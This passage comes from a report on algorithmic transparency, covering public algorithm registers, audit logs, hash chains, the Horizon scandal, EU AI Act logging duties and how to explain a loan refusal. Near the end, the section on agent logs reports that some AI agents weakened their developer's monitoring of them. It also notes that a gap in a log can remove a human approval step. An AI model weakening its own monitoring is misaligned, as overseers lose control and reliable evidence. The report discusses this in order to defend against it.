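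Each record begins with a short summary for general readers. A more detailed part has fields for who is responsible, why the organisation uses the tool, what staff decide, how people can appeal, how the model performs, what data it uses, what the risks are, and what impact assessments exist. Das and Guha found a field for appeals only in the US inventory, but the UK's full template also has one.

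The government made the standard mandatory across central government in 2024. In May 2025 the repository held 59 records, 53 of them from the previous 12 months, according to Data in Government's *Making the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) mandatory across government* (2025). The rollout was still under way in February 2026, when a minister described it to Parliament as phased (Parallel Parliament, *Government Departments*, 2026). Das and Guha counted 133 records that summer.

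The number of missing records is hard to estimate. Public Sector Tech Watch, a European collection, listed 135 systems in the UK, and Das and Guha could match only six of them to official UK records. Some of the others may not need a record, since local councils don't have to publish them, and the researchers may have missed some matches because the systems had different names. Still, the overlap is too small to treat either source as a full list.

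**The Netherlands.** The Dutch national Algorithm Register opened in December 2022 with 109 entries, according to Gemeente.nu's *Meerderheid gemeenten publiceert geen risico algoritmes*. Das and Guha counted 1,507 entries by the summer of 2026. The register's publication standard has four sections (general information, responsible use, functioning and metadata), with fields for a system's purpose, human intervention, risk management, data and technical design. Peljto and colleagues point out that the standard has no separate field for training data and no place to attach a datasheet or model card, so a specialist can't go from the public summary to the detail.

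According to the Algorithm Register's *Dashboard* (2026), Amsterdam had 69 entries on 5 June 2026, Utrecht had 45 and The Hague had 43, while more than 140 of the 342 Dutch municipalities had none. Some small municipalities may have little to register. Still, the share with no entries had fallen since the Dutch data protection authority found that more than half of municipalities had registered nothing, as reported in Privacy-Web's *Algoritmeregistratie in Nederland moet beter*.

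Estimates of the share of algorithms that Dutch government bodies have published vary widely. In Open State Foundation's *Maar transparantie is wel mogelijk* (2024), campaign groups estimated that these bodies had published only 2% of their "impactful" algorithms, the Dutch term for those that significantly affect people. Organisations that have made their own inventories report much higher figures. A copy of a finance ministry letter on berthub.eu shows that the tax authority had identified 84 impactful algorithms and published 35 descriptions, some covering several algorithms. Customs had published all 48 of its own. The campaigners' estimate covered the whole public sector, while the ministry counted only algorithms its own staff had identified. The true share cannot be known without a reliable inventory.

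Many published entries also have gaps. Only 5% included a fundamental rights assessment, according to research by Nieuwenhuizen that Peljto and colleagues cite. In the Algorithm Register, Amsterdam's entry for a system that detects illegal passenger boats has nothing under human intervention, risk management or data.

The Dutch government has so far chosen not to make registration a legal duty. The junior interior minister told parliament this in a September 2025 letter, published as the Tweede Kamer's *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties* (2025). He had asked the government's audit service to test the quality and completeness of the entries.

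Nieuwenhuizen (*Algorithm Registers*, 2025) found that watchdogs and oversight authorities don't currently consider the registers useful. She still calls them "a meaningful box-ticking exercise", because an official who has to fill in an entry may start to ask whether the system is justified and what its legal basis is. This would benefit the organisation, but the public would have to trust that officials were asking these questions.

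**Australia.** Most Australian federal agencies must publish an AI transparency statement covering the whole agency. The agency explains why it uses AI and classifies its uses by type, such as workplace productivity or administrative decisions, and by area, such as service delivery or fraud detection. It must disclose where AI may significantly affect the public without human review. It also describes how it monitors its systems, protects people from harm and complies with the law, and gives a contact for questions. Agencies review their statements at least once a year.

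An agency can meet all these requirements without naming a single system, so even a full count of statements wouldn't show how many systems the government uses. The government has a library of individual uses, but only members can see it, so Das and Guha had to leave it out of their comparison. If the lender were an Australian agency, the applicant could learn from its statement that it used AI in decisions like hers, but not that there was a pass mark or that it had changed.

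### Amsterdam's holiday rental model

Amsterdam's register at first had three entries and covered only systems that the city itself ran, limits that Cath and Jansen (2021) criticized in *Dutch Comfort*. The city has since described more contentious systems. One, no longer in use, helped staff decide which social assistance applications to investigate (Algorithm Register, *Municipality of Amsterdam*).

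The Algorithm Register's entry for another retired system, *Enforcing illegal holiday rentals*, is much more detailed than most, but it omits the most important fact about the model. People in Amsterdam may rent their homes to tourists for up to 30 nights a year, to no more than four guests, and must notify the city. When a neighbour or a rental platform reported a suspected breach, the model estimated the risk that the rental was illegal, so that staff could investigate the most likely cases first.

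The entry explains how the city used the model. It lists the data, including the registered occupants' names and dates of birth, the size of the home and details of earlier cases. Staff could see which factors had raised or lowered each estimate, and they made the final decision after an investigation. The city also appointed someone to monitor the model so that staff would not trust it too much.

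The entry's "Performance" section, however, only describes the method. The model is a random forest, which averages the outputs of many decision trees, each a branching series of simple tests. Such a model can overfit, meaning it learns the quirks of past cases and does worse on new ones. The developers therefore studied how many layers the trees should have and sorted continuous values into groups.

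These are sensible precautions, but the entry gives no figure for how well they worked. Everything under the heading would be true whether inspectors had found illegal letting at one in ten of the top-ranked addresses or at nine in ten. The city could have published that proportion and compared it with what inspectors found when they chose cases without the model. It could also have investigated a sample of low-ranked reports to see how many illegal lets the model missed. The entry mentions extensive evaluation during a pilot, so the city presumably had some results. The entry also doesn't explain why the city stopped using the model.

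The impact assessment field is blank, although another field links to a document on the city's website. A blank field therefore shows little about whether anyone did the assessment, but it is good evidence that nobody checked the entry carefully before publishing it.

### Reasons for withholding information

Organisations have several reasons for publishing less than they could. Writing entries takes staff time, a vendor may claim that its model is a trade secret, and a detailed description of a security system could help an attacker. Organisations may also worry, as Leslie does, that people will game a system by getting a better result without changing what the system is supposed to measure.

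If the lender published its whole rule, the refused applicant might pay off some of her debts, which the lender should want. She might lie instead, but claiming five years in her job and no missed payments would raise her score only from 510 to 580. To qualify, she would have to lie about her debts as well, and the lender can check all these claims against payslips and credit records.

A cleverer approach would be to spread her existing debts over a longer period. If this cut her payments from 45% to 22.5% of her income, she would score exactly 600 and get the loan. Every figure on her form would be true, but she would owe as much as before and probably pay more interest.

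So the objection has some merit even for a rule this simple. But the main problem is that the rule counts monthly payments and ignores total debt. Secrecy would hide this flaw from most applicants, but not from brokers, who see enough decisions to work out the pattern. The lender would do better to count total debt too.

Secrecy is easier to defend when people can change what the system measures with little effort, the organisation can't check whether they have done so, and no better measure exists. Fraud detection can meet all these conditions. If a benefits agency announced that it investigated every claim above a certain amount, dishonest claimants would claim just below that amount.

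Lawmakers and governments have made exceptions for cases like this. The EU's database of high-risk systems has a non-public section for law enforcement, migration, asylum and border control, which authorities can still see. The Dutch finance ministry set aside a category of algorithms for exemptions in a letter to the Tweede Kamer, and the UK standard has an exemptions policy. But Nayyar, Sengupta and Venturini warn in *AI in Public Sector Transparency Tool* that broad exceptions make it easier for governments to refuse to release information of public interest.

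The gaming objection mostly concerns exact weights and thresholds, and it rarely justifies withholding anything else. A landlord who read Amsterdam's entry would learn that the model used floor area and number of rooms, but could hardly change them to avoid an inspection. An accuracy figure would not have helped anyone disguise an illegal let. A very low figure might have encouraged some landlords to take the risk, but the city could then have given it to the council or an auditor instead of publishing it, and noted this in the entry. The Dutch customs service has more reason than most to worry about evasion, yet it published descriptions of all 48 algorithms it had classed as impactful.

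Peljto and colleagues cite a survey of 34 registers in the EU, which recommends that public bodies explain and justify missing information instead of leaving a field empty. This would take little effort and would make genuine exemptions easier to defend. A reader who sees a blank field can't tell whether the organisation has something to protect or never did the work.

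## Logs and audit trails

To check how a lender treated one applicant, an auditor needs to know what the system did with the application and which earlier staff decisions affected the result. Documents about the whole system don't provide enough information for this.

The event log automatically records what a system did in each case while running, whereas Leslie's process log records what people decided about the system. At the lender, the event log gains a record with every application, while the process log might gain a few entries a month. A loan officer's decision to confirm one refusal goes in the event log because it concerns a single applicant. The head of lending's approval of a pass mark of 600 goes in the process log because it applies to every applicant.

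An auditor with only the event log could see that the lender began refusing people with scores between 500 and 600 on a certain day, but not whether anyone had approved the change. The process log would record the approval, but the auditor would still need the event log to check whether staff had entered the approved number and whom it had affected. End-to-end auditability means an unbroken audit trail from the first design choice to each individual decision, so it depends on links between the two logs.

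A version number can provide the link if it changes whenever anything that could affect a result changes. The lender's formula stayed the same when the pass mark rose, so a version number that covered only the formula would not have changed, and the auditor would have had nothing to look up.

According to a non-binding guide from Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA (2025), the record of an event usually includes the time, the user, the inputs and their sources, the outputs, links to other records, and the model's version and configuration parameters. A lender's pass mark is a configuration parameter, so a lender that followed the guide would store it with every decision.

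### The record of one refusal

Suppose the new pass mark took effect on 9 March and the lender refused the applicant on 12 March. Her record in the event log might look like this.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Record number | 20,417 |
| Time of scoring | 12 March, 10:14 |
| Inputs | Debt payments 45% of income; 20 months in current job; one missed payment in the past year |
| Sources | Credit record retrieved on 12 March at 10:13; payslips and employer's letter received on 11 March |
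| Model version | 2.4 |
| Pass mark in force | 600 |
| Score | 510 |
| System's result | Refuse |
| Human action | Loan officer 17 opened the case at 10:31 and confirmed the refusal at 10:32 |
| Notice sent | Refusal letter, 12 March, 16:05 (copy attached) |

An auditor can use this record months later to reconstruct the decision without relying on anyone's memory. The auditor first checks the 45% against the payslips, the 20 months against the employer's letter, and the missed payment against the credit record. Putting those figures into the formula gives 510, which matches the score in the record. The pass mark under version 2.4 was 600, so refusal was the correct result.

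The auditor then repeats the calculation under version 2.3, which the lender used until 8 March. The formula is the same, but the pass mark is 500, and the applicant passes by ten points. The change in the pass mark therefore decided her case.

The auditor then looks up version 2.4 in the process log. Suppose the entry shows that the head of model risk approved a test of both pass marks on 27 February, that the head of lending approved the pass mark of 600 on 5 March, and that someone checked on 9 March that staff had entered it correctly. The entry should also lead to the evidence, the repayment records of borrowers who had scored between 500 and 600, so that the auditor can judge whether it was good enough.

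If an employee had typed 600 by mistake, the auditor would find no approval for that number. The lender could then search the event log for everyone it had refused under version 2.4 with a score from 500 to 599, and reconsider their applications. Without the version number in each record, it would have to guess from the dates which applications version 2.4 had handled.

Storing the pass mark in each record also prevents it from being lost in a routine update. If the lender had kept the number only on a settings screen, staff would have erased the 500 when they typed the 600. An auditor checking the screen in the autumn would see only the latest number.

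The entry under "Human action" is less informative because it doesn't show whether the officer considered the case or simply clicked. The officer took about a minute to confirm the refusal, which is enough time to read a score but probably not to check a payslip. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap*, a 2026 conference paper, argues that logs of inputs, outputs, model versions and errors are insufficient for high-risk work that people and AI systems do together. It argues that many serious failures come from confusion over roles, poor delegation or human oversight that nobody really exercised, and that a log of the system alone will miss them.

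The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, makes a similar point about proof of oversight: "An organizational chart is not an oversight control." It asks for the reviewer's name, what that person had authority to decide, what should have triggered an intervention, and a record of what happened when the system behaved abnormally. The lender could add fields for the documents the officer opened and a short reason for the decision. An officer could paste the same reason into every case, but an auditor would notice the repetition.

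### How a hash chain exposes changes

This assumes that nobody has altered the records. Suppose the applicant complains, and an employee with access to the database changes her missed payments from one to two. Her score falls to 480, so she would have failed even at the old pass mark of 500, and raising it to 600 seems to have made no difference.

A hash chain makes changes to a log detectable. It uses a hash function, which turns text of any length into a short code of fixed length, called a hash. The same text always produces the same hash, but changing a single character produces a completely different one. SHA-256, a common hash function, produces 256-bit hashes, and nobody knows a practical way to find two different texts with the same hash.

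The system builds the chain as it writes the log:

1. It begins with a fixed starting value, h(0).
2. When it writes record 1, it joins h(0) to the text of the record and hashes the two together. The result is h(1), which it stores with the record.
3. When it writes record 2, it joins h(1) to the text of that record and hashes them to get h(2), and so on.

In general, where H is the hash function:

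h(i) = H(h(i−1) followed by record i)

Each hash therefore depends on its own record and every record before it. In a toy version that is easy to check by hand, each record consists only of a score. The function multiplies the previous hash by 7, adds the score and keeps the last three digits. The starting value is 0. The applicant's score of 510 comes between two other people's scores.

| Record | Score | Hash when written | Correct hash if record 2 becomes 480 |
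|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 640 | 640 | 640 |
| 2 | 510 | 990 | 960 |
| 3 | 705 | 635 | 425 |

For record 2, the original calculation is 7 × 640 + 510, or 4,990, which leaves 990. If the employee changes only the score, to 480, the stored hash is still 990. An auditor who repeats the calculation gets 960 and knows that something is wrong at record 2.

A more careful employee would also replace the stored hashes, writing 960 for record 2 and 425 for record 3. The chain would then be consistent, and an auditor who had only the lender's copy would find nothing wrong. But if the lender had already sent the latest hash, 635, to an outside auditor, that auditor could detect the change because 425 doesn't match 635. So a party outside the lender, such as a regulator, an auditing firm or a commercial time-stamping service, must hold the latest hash. That party doesn't need to see any applicant's data.

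The toy function is useless for security because it has only 1,000 possible results, so a forger could quickly find a false record with the same hash. SHA-256 has far too many possible results for that search to be practical. However, if the lender sends out a hash only at midnight, an employee can still rewrite that afternoon's records before then. Sending a hash every few minutes would leave much less time for this and take little extra effort.

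A well-kept chain doesn't prevent changes or restore what somebody has altered, so the lender also needs a second copy of the log. AESIA suggests making copies for everyday use at another location so that staff don't put the main records at risk. It also suggests having someone who neither develops nor administers the system capture the records, and it recommends logging access to the logs, including who opened them, when and with what permission. The employee who changed the missed payments would then have left a trace, unless they could alter the access log as well.

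### The Post Office Horizon case

The hardest problem for any log is a record that was wrong when the system wrote it. Prosecutors relied on records from Horizon, the non-AI accounting software that Fujitsu built and ran for the UK's Post Office, much as an organisation might rely on an event log.

The Post Office began installing Horizon in its branches in 1999. Subpostmasters, the self-employed people who ran most branches, entered sales and payments, and Horizon calculated how much cash the branch should have. When a branch had less, the Post Office held the subpostmaster liable and often treated the shortfall as evidence of theft or false accounting. Between 1999 and 2015, courts convicted more than 900 people in cases that relied on Horizon data, and the Post Office brought about 700 of those prosecutions.

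About 550 claimants sued the Post Office, and in December 2019 the High Court judge, Peter Fraser, found that bugs in Horizon had caused discrepancies in branch accounts. He also found that Fujitsu staff could insert, edit or delete branch transactions remotely without the subpostmaster knowing, which the Post Office had long denied. The Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions in April 2021, and Parliament quashed hundreds more by statute in 2024.

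Horizon kept logs, but they failed as an audit trail. Some transactions that Fujitsu's staff inserted could appear under the subpostmaster's identifier, so the records could be wrong about who made them. Fujitsu held the detailed transaction data, which subpostmasters couldn't readily access during a dispute. Fujitsu also kept a log of known errors, which the Post Office resisted disclosing in the civil case. A defendant could therefore see the size of the shortfall but had little chance of connecting it to a bug or an engineer's intervention.

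The law made matters worse because, from 2000, courts in England and Wales presumed that a computer had been working properly unless there was evidence that it hadn't. The people who needed that evidence usually had no access to it.

A hash chain would have solved only part of this problem. If outsiders had held the hashes, an engineer could not have edited or deleted a stored transaction without creating a mismatch. But there would have been no mismatch if an engineer had added a new transaction under the subpostmaster's identifier, since logs are designed to accept new records, or if a bug had recorded the wrong amount. A court could easily mistake proof that a record hasn't changed for proof that it is true.

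The lender should therefore require everyone who can write to the log, including the vendor's engineers, to do so under their own identity. It should also link the log to its list of known faults, so that anyone examining record 20,417 can see what was wrong with version 2.4 on 12 March. If the applicant says that she missed no payments, the lender should check with the bank that reported the missed payment, because the lender's own log only shows what the bank reported.

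### Logging duties in the EU's AI Act

Article 12 of the EU's AI Act will require high-risk AI systems, which include systems that judge whether people are creditworthy, to be technically able to log events automatically throughout their life. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12*, the logs must cover events relevant to identifying situations in which the system may present a risk or undergo a "substantial modification", to the provider's monitoring of the system after sale, and to the deployer's monitoring of it in use.

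The article lists minimum log contents for only one kind of system, remote biometric identification, such as software that picks out faces in a crowd. These logs must include when each use began and ended, which database the system searched, the input that led to a match, and the people who verified the result. The article has no such list for credit scoring, so a lender could log every score, leave out the pass mark and still argue that it had complied.

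The argument might depend on whether a new pass mark is a substantial modification. The Act defines this as a change after launch that the provider did not foresee in its first conformity assessment, and that affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. A provider that had planned from the start for pass marks between 500 and 650 could say it had foreseen the move to 600. This seems a poor reason to leave the change out of the log, because an auditor would use the log to check what the provider had done.

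Article 19 requires providers to keep the logs, and the European Commission's *Article 26* requires the same of deployers in nearly identical wording. Both must keep the logs under their control for a period suited to the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law provides otherwise. Banks and other financial institutions with governance duties under EU financial law must keep the logs with their other financial records.

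The phrase "under their control" matters when a lender buys its scoring system. If the software runs on the vendor's computers, the vendor may have the logs while the lender has only the score and a copy of the letter. Both companies would have met their duties, but the lender couldn't reconstruct a refusal without the vendor's help. Any contract terms on access to information should therefore cover the logs.

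None of these duties applies yet. They were due to apply on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), published nine days earlier, postponed them. According to the law firm Lewis Silkin (2026), the new date is 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, such as employment and education, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers. Annex III also includes credit scoring. The amending regulation cites late technical standards as one reason compliance proved more burdensome than expected.

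The two standards for logging are still unfinished. Smith (2026), in *Two standards, one architecture*, explains that the international standard, ISO/IEC 24970, provides the technical foundation, and the European standard, prEN 18229-1, relates that work to the AI Act. Like EN 18286, the quality management standard, prEN 18229-1 can bring a presumption of compliance once the EU has accepted it. By June 2026, the international standard had reached its final draft, and the European one had just gone out to national standards bodies for comment.

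The draft in CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) covers much that Article 12 leaves open. It has clauses on choosing which events to log, reassessing that choice over time, storing and protecting logs, and respecting privacy. A separate clause deals with events that may indicate a substantial modification, and a provider might learn from it whether to log a new pass mark. The draft could still change before publication. The catalogue entry for CEN-CENELEC's *prEN ISO/IEC 24970* (2025) gave June 2027 as the planned date for the European edition of the international standard. If that date holds, providers will have less than six months to adapt before the logging duties begin.

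Outsiders have also had trouble seeing how European AI standards are developed. In *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026), a notice from 27 November, European Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho asks the European Commission to raise this with the organisations that write the standards.

### How long to keep the logs

An event log detailed enough to reconstruct a decision about someone also contains detailed personal information. The applicant's record contains her debts, employment, missed payment and payslips. In AESIA's more intimate examples, a log for an insulin system could include a patient's blood glucose and other medicines, and one for an attendance system could include an image of each employee's face.

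The AI Act sets a six-month minimum for keeping logs, unless EU data protection law provides otherwise. That law requires organisations to delete personal data once they no longer need it. The German data protection blog datenschutz notizen describes the six-month minimum as a baseline for retention schedules. The period that suits the system's purpose may be much longer.

Six months would be too short a time for the lender to keep its records, because it plans a review six months after changing the pass mark. It would start deleting records from the first days under the new mark, including the applicant's, just as the review began. To find out whether 600 was the right pass mark, the lender would also have to compare scores with repayment over several years.

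But very little of that work requires names. Once the time for complaints has passed, the lender could delete the applicant's name, address and payslips and keep the score, the model version, the pass mark and the result. It could still count how many people the new pass mark had excluded. A rare combination of job history and debts might identify someone even without a name, so the lender should round those figures or delete them.

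Fairness testing complicates this, because to find out whether the new mark had mostly excluded parents returning to work, the lender would need to know which applicants they were. That information is more sensitive than anything in the formula. One solution is to run the test while the full records still exist, put the results in the process log, and then delete the personal details. A real drawback is that nobody could later test for a group the lender hadn't thought of.

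The period for complaints should be generous. Early deletion can benefit the lender more than the applicant, even if it looks like respect for her privacy, because she can't prove a mistake once the evidence is gone. AESIA advises that somebody should authorise and document every deletion, and that nobody should destroy records involved in legal proceedings without permission. Records involved in an applicant's complaint should have the same protection.

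Deleting records can also break a hash chain, since nobody can recalculate a hash without the record. If the lender deletes the oldest records first, it can keep the hash of the last deleted record as the chain's new starting value. To be able to delete one person's details from the middle of the chain, the lender can store the details separately from the start and put only their hash in the chained record. Deleting the details then leaves the chain intact.

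That hash also needs protection, because there are few enough plausible combinations of debt payments, months in a job and missed payments that a computer could hash them all until one matched. The system should therefore add a long random number to the details before hashing them, and the lender should delete that number along with the details.

### Logs for AI agents

The lender's scoring rule does one calculation, so one record can describe it. An AI agent works through a task in many steps and decides along the way which tools to use, such as a database search or an email account. If the lender had an agent prepare applications for scoring, the agent would retrieve the applicant's credit record, decide which debts to count, add up the payments, divide the total by her income and pass the result to the formula.

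Now suppose the agent had counted a car loan she had already repaid, and this loan made up half of the payments. The correct figure would be 22.5%, just low enough for her to be approved. The record of her refusal would still show a correct calculation from 45% to 510. An auditor who compared the percentage with her credit record might notice the error, but would need a record of the agent's steps to find its cause and determine whether it had harmed other applicants.

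*A Three-Pillar Governance Framework for Safe and Trustworthy AI Agents* (Cheng, Cheng and Siu, 2026) recommends logging an agent's objectives, permissions, settings and applicable policies when it starts. While the agent works, the system should record its actions, the tools it uses, its intermediate results, its contacts with outside systems and any human intervention. By the end, the log should include at least each change of state (such as from running to waiting for approval), the agent's activities, its decisions and any cases it escalated, and its interactions with people.

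Recording an agent's permissions and policies at the start of every task brings part of the process log into the event log. These are decisions people made in advance, and the record links each action to the rules in force at the time, as the version number does for the loan formula. The framework also calls for logging the agent's "reasoning traces", the text it produces while working out what to do. An auditor should treat that text as another output, because it may not accurately describe what determined the action.

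Cheng and colleagues illustrate the framework with an agent that answers customers' emails, but they don't present the example as a test of whether the framework works. A person was supposed to approve each email after the agent drafted it. The log shows that a language model decided when to ask for approval by reading the agent's progress records. It found an entry for a finished email and asked for approval. If the entry had been missing, the model might never have asked. When software uses a log to decide whether a human should step in, a gap in the log can remove both the human check and the evidence of what the agent did.

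Anyone can recalculate 510 from the formula, but an agent built on a language model may take different steps when run again on the same documents. The auditor therefore needs a log of what the agent read and produced the first time, which makes the log longer and more invasive. An agent that reads three months of bank statements to calculate one percentage may leave all three months in the log, including payments to a doctor or a trade union. The lender could store the figures the agent extracted, with references to the statements, and delete the statements earlier.

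*So There's a Catch-22 Here* (Naik, Passi and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 13 employees of a large technology company who had each built a tool in which several agents worked together. One said that developers usually start to think about transparency "when things don't go as expected". To find out why something had happened, this person wanted an audit log of what information the agents fetched and why, how they chose their tools, and how they interacted. Another wanted to know what information each agent had at every moment, because errors could enter through it.

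A third participant described the catch-22 in the title. Transparency matters for long-term trust, but people considering a new system first want to see that it works, so builders have little reason to provide transparency early. This delay is a bigger problem for logs than for most documents, because a team can write a model card late, even if it has forgotten some details, but it can't recover steps the system never recorded.

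The interviews covered early adopters at one company, and most of their tools served their own everyday work. None of them spoke as a loan applicant whom an agent had refused. Several thought users would prefer a simple summary to a full trace, which is plausible for users who want to get on with a task. A refused loan applicant would probably want a summary too, but she would also need someone acting for her to be able to check it against the trace.

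In October 2026, OpenAI reported that some of its AI agents had weakened the company's monitoring of them, so organisations need to keep an agent's logs where the agent can't change them or switch them off. One way is for the tools the agent uses to keep their own records too. The credit bureau's computers, for example, would log each request for the applicant's file, and the lender could compare that log with the agent's.

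## What a plain-language explanation of a decision contains

An auditor can reconstruct the loan refusal from record 20,417 in the lender's log, but the applicant shouldn't have to. The lender already has the facts she needs, though someone still has to decide which ones to give her and how to order and word them.

### From the model's terms to everyday reasons

Leslie requires explanations to be "socially meaningful", which means given in everyday terms instead of the model's. This requirement is based on four aspects of human reasoning: formal logic, an understanding of what each part of a thing does, an understanding of social life, and moral judgement.

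The logic of the refusal is the sum 700 − 180 + 20 − 30. The debt part of the rule lowers the scores of people with less money to spare. In social terms, nearly half of the applicant's pay is gone before she buys any food, and a cut in her hours could leave her unable to meet another repayment. The moral question is whether this is a fair reason to refuse her. A letter containing only the sum would be accurate, but most applicants could not use it.

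A translation can also add things the model never measured. The lender might turn "20 months in current job" into "unstable employment", but that may be false, since she could have left a job of ten years for a better one. "You cannot afford this loan" would be worse, because the lender's rule doesn't include the amount she asked to borrow, so the lender hasn't tested whether she could afford it.

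A statistical pattern may also fail to provide a good reason for a decision. The ICO's *Translate the rationale of your system’s results* explains that most of these models find correlations, and a correlation doesn't show that one thing causes another or that the pattern fits a particular person. In the ICO's example, a model rejects a job candidate who spent several years caring for family full-time, because long periods of unemployment correlate with poor work performance. Whoever reviews the case has to ask whether the correlation should count for much here. If it shouldn't, the reviewer has no good reason to give the candidate, however the explanation is worded.

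### The refusal letter

A usable explanation has to cover the decision itself, the main reasons, the data and their sources, and the part a person played. It should also cover what the decision means for the recipient, and how to correct the data or ask for a review. Suppose the lender's standard notice reads: "We cannot offer you a loan because your score was below our threshold." It covers the decision and almost nothing else. The lender could send this instead:

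> We have decided not to offer you a loan, mainly because 45% of your income already goes on debt payments, which leaves you less to repay a new loan if your circumstances change. A missed payment in the past year and your short time in your current job (20 months) also counted against you, but we would have refused the application even without them. These figures come from your payslips, your employer's letter and the credit record we retrieved on 12 March. Our scoring system gave you 510 points, and you needed 600. The required score was 500 until 8 March. A loan officer confirmed the result but did not recheck your documents. You can apply again at any time. Under our current rules, and with everything else the same, you would reach 600 if your debt payments took up no more than 22.5% of your income. If any figure is wrong, or you would like a different officer to reconsider, you can reply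 to this letter and we will answer within 14 days.

The first paragraph gives her a reason she can check and perhaps act on. Debt comes first because it accounts for 180 of the 250 points between her score and the maximum of 760. If the lender had led with her 20 months in the job, she might have concluded that she only had to wait, but waiting alone would never raise her score above 580.

If the explanation names the sources, she knows where to look for a mistake. If the missed payment belongs to someone else, she knows the error is in her credit record and can take it up with the bank that reported the payment. Correcting the error would raise her score only to 540, so the lender would still refuse her, but she would want the record fixed before another lender saw it.

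Without the sentence about 8 March, the applicant might hear that a colleague with identical figures got a loan at the start of the month, and suspect discrimination or a mistake. She also learns from the sentence what to ask about next. Many lenders would prefer to leave it out because it could prompt a complaint. The letter needn't contain the repayment evidence behind the new pass mark, as long as she can get an answer when she asks.

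The sentence about the loan officer is also awkward, because the lender has to admit that the officer didn't recheck the documents. "A member of our team reviewed your application" would sound better, but it suggests a more thorough review, and the log shows that the officer confirmed the refusal about a minute after opening the case. A lender that finds this embarrassing can have its officers recheck the documents.

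The 22.5% figure is a counterfactual explanation, a statement of what would have had to be different for the decision to change. It is more useful than advice to "reduce your debts" because she can work out how much has to change. The explanation includes the words "under our current rules" because the lender has just changed its pass mark and may do so again. Giving the figure also draws attention to the loophole of spreading the same debts over a longer period, which is another reason to close it.

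### Versions for a loan officer and an auditor

The letter would be of limited use to the loan officer, who must decide whether to accept the system's result, and of even less use to an auditor. Leslie describes the aims of several such readers. The person the decision is about wants a fair result that makes sense and to know what might change it. An advocate, such as a lawyer or care worker, wants to protect that person's interests and help them understand what is happening. The staff member using the system needs to reach a decision that fits the person's circumstances and rests on evidence.

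| Reader | What the reader has to decide | What to add to the facts in the letter |
|---|---|---|
| Applicant | Whether to correct a figure, ask for a review or apply again later | Nothing at first, but more on request |
| Her adviser | Whether she has grounds for a challenge | The full scoring rule, copies of the documents, and the reasons for the new pass mark |
| Loan officer | Whether to follow the system's result | The points for each factor, how often people with similar scores fail to repay, and what the rule leaves out |
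| Auditor | Whether the lender followed its own rules, and whether the rules were sound | The model version, the approvals, the test results and the records of other applicants |

The officer needs an explanation before the decision, while the applicant gets hers afterwards. The most valuable part of the officer's version may be the list of what the rule leaves out. Suppose half of the applicant's debt payments go to a car loan that she will finish paying off next month. The rule counts the loan in full because it ignores end dates. An officer who sees only "510: refuse" has little reason to check when her debts end unless the explanation mentions this omission.

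The auditor's version contains other people's data, so the lender can't send it to the applicant unchanged. Technical staff and lawyers raised this problem in discussions that the ICO and the Turing Institute held with industry in March 2019. They also worried that too much detail might increase distrust by revealing how complicated a system was. That concern is a reason to give the applicant a shorter version, but all the versions must agree. If the officer's screen listed debt as the main factor and the applicant's letter listed time in the job, one of them would be wrong.

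Leslie also advises organisations to start with the needs of the most disadvantaged people a decision affects. For the lender, this could mean testing the letter first with people who read with difficulty or have little English. They might find "45% of your income" harder to understand than "£45 of every £100 you earn".

### The six steps in the ICO and Turing guidance

The ICO and Turing guidance divides preparing an explanation into six tasks, most of which come well before any decision. A 2021 workbook by Leslie and Morgan Briggs, which accompanies the guidance, includes an invented practice case. A neighbour reports a concern about the Smith family's child. A care worker visits, interviews the family and the neighbour, and consults a statistical model. The model estimates the child's risk at 90.36% and classifies any child above 50% as at risk. The care worker concludes that the child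 should go into care, and the parents ask why.

The organisation first chooses which of the six explanation types to prioritise, usually rationale and responsibility. The Smiths would also need the data explanation early, because they dispute what the records mean. They attribute two earlier referrals to an angry neighbour and consider their one previous period of contact with children's services, five years ago, unnecessary. One parent's criminal record dates from a political demonstration two decades ago.

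The second task is to collect and prepare the data, recording its sources, quality and any repairs so that decisions can be explained later. In the Smiths' case, the team filled gaps in the council's records with averages. If any figure for the Smiths was an average, they should be told, because it would describe other families.

Third, the team builds a system from which it can extract reasons. The workbook's team chose logistic regression, a method that adds up weighted factors and converts the total into a probability. The workbook lists every weight, so a reader can redo the calculation. The two referrals add most to the Smiths' estimate, followed by the past contact with services. Removing only the referrals lowers the estimated risk from 90% to 54%, and removing only the past contact lowers it to 71%. Removing both lowers it to about 24%, far below the 50% threshold. The parents are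 disputing the facts that put their child above that threshold.

The fourth task is to translate the result into reasons that the family can understand. In the model, a child "at risk" means one whom the authorities took into care within six months of a referral. The 90% is therefore an estimate of how likely the authorities are to take the child into care, based on their past decisions. A care worker who told the parents that their child had a 90% chance of coming to harm would be explaining the result plainly but incorrectly. The parents should also learn that in testing, 14% of the children whom the model marked as at risk had not gone into care.

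Fifth, the organisation trains the staff who will use the system. The ICO's *Summary of the tasks to undertake* recommends teaching them that the system supports human judgement and doesn't replace it. They should know its limits and learn to recognise when people trust automated results too much or too little. The Smiths' care worker, for example, would need enough confidence to look into the neighbour's motives even when the system shows 90.36%.

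The last task is to assemble and deliver the explanation. The ICO's *Consider how to build and present your explanation* recommends doing so in layers, with the most important parts first and the rest easy to find. In the ICO's *Example of building and presenting an explanation of a cancer diagnosis*, a doctor tells the patient face to face about the reasons for the result, its consequences, who is responsible and how well the system performs. The patient may also see the scan with the suspicious area highlighted. Details about the data and fairness come in a second layer, on paper or in an app. That order suits a scan, whose contents a patient is unlikely to contest, but it would not suit the Smiths.

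The ICO also treats an explanation as the start of a conversation with a competent person. This would help the loan applicant, who might ring to ask what would happen if she waited a year. If she missed no payments and stayed in her job, she would have a clean record and 32 months of employment there, and she could spend up to 33% of her income on debt instead of 22.5%. The lender couldn't fit every such answer into a letter.

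The ICO suggests giving people the process-based parts of the explanation before the decision, and notes that some lenders could show applicants in advance which factors matter and how they combine. With a rule this simple, the lender could put a calculator on its website, and the applicant would have found out about the 510 before she applied.

The workbook leaves workshop groups to write the explanation for the Smiths. This is a good exercise, but it doesn't test the six tasks well because nobody has to give the explanation to a family that has lost a child.

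### Questions in the Australian impact assessment tool

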